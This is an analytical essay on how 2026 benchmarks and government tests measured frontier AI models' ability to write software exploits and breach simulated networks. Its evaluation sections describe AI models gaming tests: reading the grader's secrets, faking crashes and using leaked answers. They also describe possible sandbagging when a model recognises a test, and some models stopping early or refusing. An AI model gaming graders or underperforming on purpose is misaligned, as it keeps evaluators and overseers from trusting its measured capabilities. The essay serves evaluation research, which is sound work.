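Anthropic says it monitored refusals when testing Opus 4.6 and saw no loss of performance from them. After each ExploitBench run, an automatic check searches the transcript for typical refusals and several kinds of cheating. Such a check could miss a model that agrees to help but then makes little effort. Companies can avoid most of this problem by testing a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. Outsiders can at least report the success rate with and without the refused runs.

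Shortcuts inflate scores. In early versions of ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley found that a model could read the grader's secrets from the disk or make the program exit in a way that looked like a crash. They closed both routes. A stronger model may be better at both finding shortcuts and writing exploits, so an apparent jump in ability could come from either.

When testers find that a model used a shortcut, they should remove the shortcut and run the task again rather than count it as a failure. Anthropic did this after flagging 11 unintended solutions by Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a web-search test. With the leaked answers removed, the model still answered eight of the 11 correctly, and its total score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

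A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. It could hold back to appear less dangerous, or attack more freely because it assumes that nothing is real. If the newer model recognises tests more often, that may explain part of the difference in scores. Researchers could check by placing the same flaw in an obvious practice task and in a realistic project, then comparing the results. Developers can also inhibit the internal representations they associate with recognising an evaluation, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6 in some tests, including one of biological knowledge. The same technique could be useful in tests of exploitation.

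### Turns, tokens, money or hours

Whether models get an equal budget depends on what researchers count. Lee and Brumley count turns. They argue that a limit on money would favour models with cheap tokens, since prices among the models they tested varied about tenfold, and that a limit on time would favour companies whose servers happened to be fast that day. They point out that some models got about eight times as many turns as others in ExploitGym's two-hour runs. In their own tests, the number of turns models needed to reach the same tier varied by about a factor of two, but the time they took varied by more than a factor of ten.

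A turn limit can also bias the comparison, because a model can think for a long time before each tool call or fit a whole series of experiments into one script. The amount of text per turn varied about threefold among the models on ExploitBench. A token limit would account for this, although large models use more computation per token than small ones.

The best unit for measuring the budget depends on the purpose of the test. Money is most useful for estimating how many attacks a criminal group could afford, hours for deciding how quickly to install a patch, and turns or tokens for comparing skill. Researchers can also set a generous limit, record all four, and work out afterwards how many runs would have succeeded under any smaller limit. This works only if the scaffold doesn't show the model its remaining budget, because the model might have planned differently with a smaller one. If a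 new model is far ahead after two hours but not after the same number of tokens, faster servers are a more likely explanation than a new ability.

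## Whether 2026 brought a jump

Two results from 2026 look like sudden jumps, but other tests from that year, some of them on the same models, show fast and fairly regular progress. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could regularly write exploits that the company's earlier models had almost never managed. In December, AISI reported that two new OpenAI models had broken into a simulated network in every completed run, while an older one had always failed.

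### From two exploits to 181

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Carlini and colleagues report that when Anthropic asked it to exploit them, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview later made five attempts at each of 50 crashes and wrote a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts (72%). In 29 more, it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, but did not complete the exploit.

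Compounding steps can account for some of this difference. Suppose that an exploit takes 20 equally reliable steps and that Opus 4.6 succeeded 1% of the time. Its reliability per step would then be about 79%, and Mythos Preview's about 98.4%. This is a smaller change than from 1% to 72%, but the failure rate per step would still have fallen by a factor of about 13 between models announced two months apart.

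The comparison is not well controlled. Anthropic turned the experiment into a fixed benchmark only when it tested Mythos Preview. The 50 crashes may also share underlying flaws, so one good technique could account for many of the 181 successes. Both models attacked a test program that imitates part of Firefox but lacks the browser's process sandbox, which limits what an attacker can reach after taking over a page. Anthropic called Opus 4.6's exploits "crude" for this reason, and Mythos Preview's exploits have the same limitation.

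The gap was smaller in Anthropic's later test on patched Firefox flaws, where Mythos Preview exploited eight and Opus 4.6 exploited one. This is partly because the test counted each flaw once, however often a model exploited it.

The two models were also much closer at the previous stage, triggering a flaw. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce 1,507 known flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% and Opus 4.6 on 67%. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) mention in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* that Claude's success rate on CyberGym had already doubled in four months, and its rate on Cybench had earlier doubled in six. Mythos Preview's 16-point lead over Opus 4.6 on CyberGym does not look like a break from that pace.

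### ExploitGym

Wang and colleagues compared how well models from several companies write complete exploits. Their benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks based on real flaws that developers have since patched. Of the tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 involve V8 and 193 involve the Linux kernel.

The agent gets the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has to turn that input into an exploit that runs code with permissions an attacker should not have. As proof, it must retrieve a random flag that only such code can reach. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt to check that the exploit used the intended flaw. In a sample of 58 successful attempts, one judge agreed with human experts on all 58 and a second agreed on 56.

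In the main test, each model made one attempt of up to two hours at each task, with the main mitigations off. The AI companies also switched off the filters that normally block such requests. Wang and colleagues then turned the mitigations on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Solved | Programs | V8 | Kernel | Flags, any flaw | Solved again with mitigations on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
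| Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 65 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

Among Anthropic's models, the number of tasks solved rose tenfold, from 15 to 157 with Mythos Preview. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was already available when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, solved 54. Mythos Preview solved about three times as many, and its odds of success were 3.3 times as high. Successive Claude models had earlier improved their odds on Cybench by factors of 2.5 and 3.5. The two benchmarks are different, but the 3.3-fold gain is not obviously out of line with those earlier ones.

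OpenAI's models improved steadily. GPT-5.5 solved 2.2 times as many tasks as GPT-5.4. On the later, 869-task version of the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293 tasks, 2.3 times as many as GPT-5.5, according to the totals listed by Wang, Guo and colleagues. The second comparison holds only if both models had the same time limit. The 293 tasks are about a third of the benchmark, but nobody knows how many of the flaws are exploitable, so the highest possible score may be well below 869.

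The results with mitigations on look more like a jump. Mythos Preview solved 45 tasks and GPT-5.4 solved three, a fifteenfold difference compared with threefold when mitigations were off. The V8 mitigations include the sandbox that stopped most models on ExploitBench. With them on, Mythos Preview repeated 17 of its 38 V8 successes and GPT-5.5 repeated only three of its 27.

OpenAI's models also improved abruptly on the kernel tasks. GPT-5.4 solved one of them and GPT-5.5 solved 22, more than Mythos Preview. That increase would have been hard to predict from GPT-5.4's result. Wang and colleagues treat success on the kernel as an especially important sign of skill. Other running programs keep changing the kernel's memory, many of the flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong.

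### What else affected the scores

Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but solved only 7 tasks to the older model's 15. Its average attempt lasted 14 minutes, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, because it often decided that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. The lower total may mainly reflect this earlier stopping rather than a loss of ability. With so few tasks solved, luck could also explain much of the difference.

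Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview up to six hours per task. Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks in the first half hour and almost none after that, so giving up early does not explain its low score. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, so a short time limit makes the gap between the two models look smaller.

Refusals account for little of the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, but at its usual success rate it would have solved only about two of them. Even if it had solved all 36, its total would have been 90, still lower than GPT-5.5's.

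Safety filters would have affected the results far more. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any task, and in 88% of tasks the filters blocked it before its first action. Safeguards also change between models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers who can test only the public versions might therefore measure a fall in ability even though the underlying model has improved.

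The size of Mythos Preview's lead also depends on whether to count exploits that used a flaw other than the intended one. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them. Often an agent had found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one it was given. More rarely, it gave up on the intended flaw as hopeless and looked for another. If all captured flags count, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks from 31% to 8%, and its lead over Opus 4.6 from tenfold to sixfold. A real attacker could use any flaw that works, but the larger totals mix exploiting flaws with finding them, and possibly with remembering them, since the tasks use old software whose other flaws may be public.

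The models also ran in different scaffolds, mostly their developers' own (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI). Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues write that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. Nobody has published a test without that file, so its effect is unknown. But a better scaffold is unlikely to explain most of Mythos Preview's lead, because Mythos Preview was also far ahead on ExploitBench, where every model used the same scaffold.

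Anthropic ran the tests of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and only Claude judged those attempts. The sample of 58 included 28 exploits that had used the wrong flaw. Claude wrongly accepted two of them and made no other mistakes. At a rate of two mistakes in 58, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes should not have counted, which is too few to matter.

### Stealing from smart contracts

Anthropic has also published some of the clearest evidence for a trend. Its SCONE-bench tests whether models can attack smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money. The model has to find a flaw in a contract and write an exploit that steals the funds in a simulation. Cheng and colleagues used 12 real exploits reported after 1 January 2026, later than any of the models' training data. They gave each model eight attempts per contract and converted the stolen funds into dollars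 at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack.

Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. The revenue of Anthropic's models has grown roughly exponentially with release date. It doubled every 1.1 months before Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and has doubled every 0.7 months since. At the faster rate, Mythos Preview's lead of about 75% amounts to less than three weeks of progress. On this test, improvement sped up before Mythos Preview, which roughly kept to the faster pace.

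But revenue is an erratic measure of skill. Contracts hold very different sums, so a model can double its total by exploiting one more of the 12. For example, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 exploited a contract called Truebit, and only Mythos Preview exploited one called Makina. The trend also can't last on a fixed set of contracts, because doubling every 0.7 months would multiply revenue by about 145,000 in a year. A record of how often each model exploited each contract would better show whether skill grew smoothly.

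### Time horizons

Another way to look for a break is to measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its short security tasks, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

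In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either rate predicted. AISI wrote that it was unclear whether these results were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

The size of the surprise is hard to measure because the models reached the test's upper limit. Extending Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon at the faster rate gives about 45 minutes by April 2026. Sonnet 4.5 was not quite the best model of its time, so this forecast is somewhat low. But Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that AISI expected to take an expert at least eight hours, and it solved them in every attempt. The longest task in the set is 12 hours, so Mythos Preview's horizon could be about that long or far longer.

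AISI's estimates for these long tasks are also uncertain. It timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and has only a few timings for the six longest. Without the token limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made similar estimates in a study with ten professional security experts. It found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, given two million tokens, succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. These results describe the trend that Mythos Preview departed from, so they can't show whether the departure lasted.

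The Firefox result also implies a large departure from the trend. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, as in Ord's formula, a rise in the success rate from 1% to 72% on the same task requires a time horizon about 14 times as long. At AISI's rate of 4.7 months per doubling, that increase would take a year and a half.

The jump looks smaller on broader sets of tests. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them about writing exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, so at the old rate models would have reached its level around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. This is probably the best available estimate of the size of the jump, because it depends less on the difficulty of any one test.

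The scores were closer still on AISI's expert-level security tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 48.6% for Opus 4.7, 52.4% for GPT-5.4, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack, in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start Anthropic had promised defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

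GPT-5.5's arrival within weeks shows that the gain was not limited to Anthropic. The gain may still have been sudden, because both companies could have passed the same threshold at about the same time, for instance by training larger models or using similar new methods.

Results from versions of a single model are more informative. The later version of Mythos Preview did better than the first on both of AISI's simulated attacks, so part of the improvement happened while one model was being developed. If outsiders could test many versions of each model, the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview might turn out to be several smaller ones.

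### Zero Energy

The most striking result of late 2026 comes from the AI Security Institute's (AISI) *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier simulations, but it left none in this one. It spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

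The success counts and the median time and cost of each solution appear in Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which a technical fault cut short. The five hours in the headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

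The score on Zero Energy rose from 0% to 100% between a model released in July and its successor. Because Zero Energy is a single task, even a moderate improvement in the model could cause that jump. On Irregular's FrontierCyber, which is much more varied, the July model solved 15% of the challenges and its successor solved 38%.

Models with the same success rate can still differ greatly in performance. Both Astra models succeeded every time, but the newer one needed only about a third of the time and 40% of the money. Sol may have got much further than its predecessors before failing, and counting the stages it completed would show whether it did. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

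According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but were in roughly the position of an attacker who has already got inside, which made the test easier than planned. The error probably doesn't explain why only the Astra models succeeded, unless Sol somehow started without the same access.

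AISI also found that the Astra models treated the network as a research problem, testing hypotheses and building or repairing tools, which it had not seen in its simulations before. This could be a sign of a new ability. But a planted route gives a model less reason to do this kind of research, so the change in behaviour may be partly due to the change in the test.

### Who calls it a jump

Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic call Mythos Preview's exploit development "a step-change over previous frontier models". Their main evidence is that it produced complete exploits, both in benchmarks and against previously unknown flaws, and they often compare it with earlier Claude models. But in May 2026 they expected equally capable models to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Carlini and colleagues, also at Anthropic, see no sign of progress levelling off.

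AISI, which relies on its own tasks and simulated networks, describes the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as "some of the largest jumps" since it began testing, but it has been more careful than Anthropic about what they mean for the long-term trend. After Zero Energy, it described a rapid advance since April. NCSC is less cautious in the title of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

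OpenAI gives a model a risk rating of Critical if the model can, without human help, develop working zero-day exploits of all severities in many hardened, critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. It first said that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, then concluded that Astra met the threshold. OODA Loop quotes the company as calling Astra "the first model we are designating at this level".

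In a rating system like this, even a small improvement can change a model's rating if it crosses the threshold, so the new rating alone is not evidence of a jump. Zero Energy is more useful because it tests the second criterion directly, and AISI says the result supports OpenAI's rating.

Sceptics have relied mainly on Fort's result from testing small models on the FreeBSD flaw. That result counts against a jump in recognising flaws, but Anthropic's strongest evidence is about writing exploits, which Fort did not test.

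Many of the disagreements arise because tests measure different things. Tests of triggering flaws, and of short tasks across many areas of security, mostly show a continuing trend with an unusually good result in April 2026. Tests of complete exploits show a much sharper rise, especially with mitigations on. Gradual improvement in the underlying skills would produce this pattern, because a complete exploit requires several steps to succeed and many exploits face the same obstacles. A new skill needed only in the later stages would also produce it.

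### Fully hardened targets

The 2026 models still have limits, but these are difficult to define because it is unclear what counts as "hardened". Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. OpenAI's Critical rating refers to "hardened" targets, not "fully hardened" ones. Zero Energy could reasonably be called hardened because it follows many good security practices, but it had only automated controls, with no security team to detect and respond to intruders.

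Thesis9 points out that the network is also smaller than most companies' and has no cloud systems or real users. That gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI plans to test breaking in and moving around inside separately, by starting some runs outside the network and others inside it.

Mythos Preview's results against well-defended software are mixed. It combined four flaws into a browser exploit that escaped two sandboxes, a much harder task than the Firefox benchmark. It also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, which keeps customers' virtual computers separate on a shared physical machine. The flaw let a program inside a virtual computer write to memory outside it, but Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw into a working exploit. Anthropic has not said how many such attempts failed, so these examples don't show how often the model succeeds.
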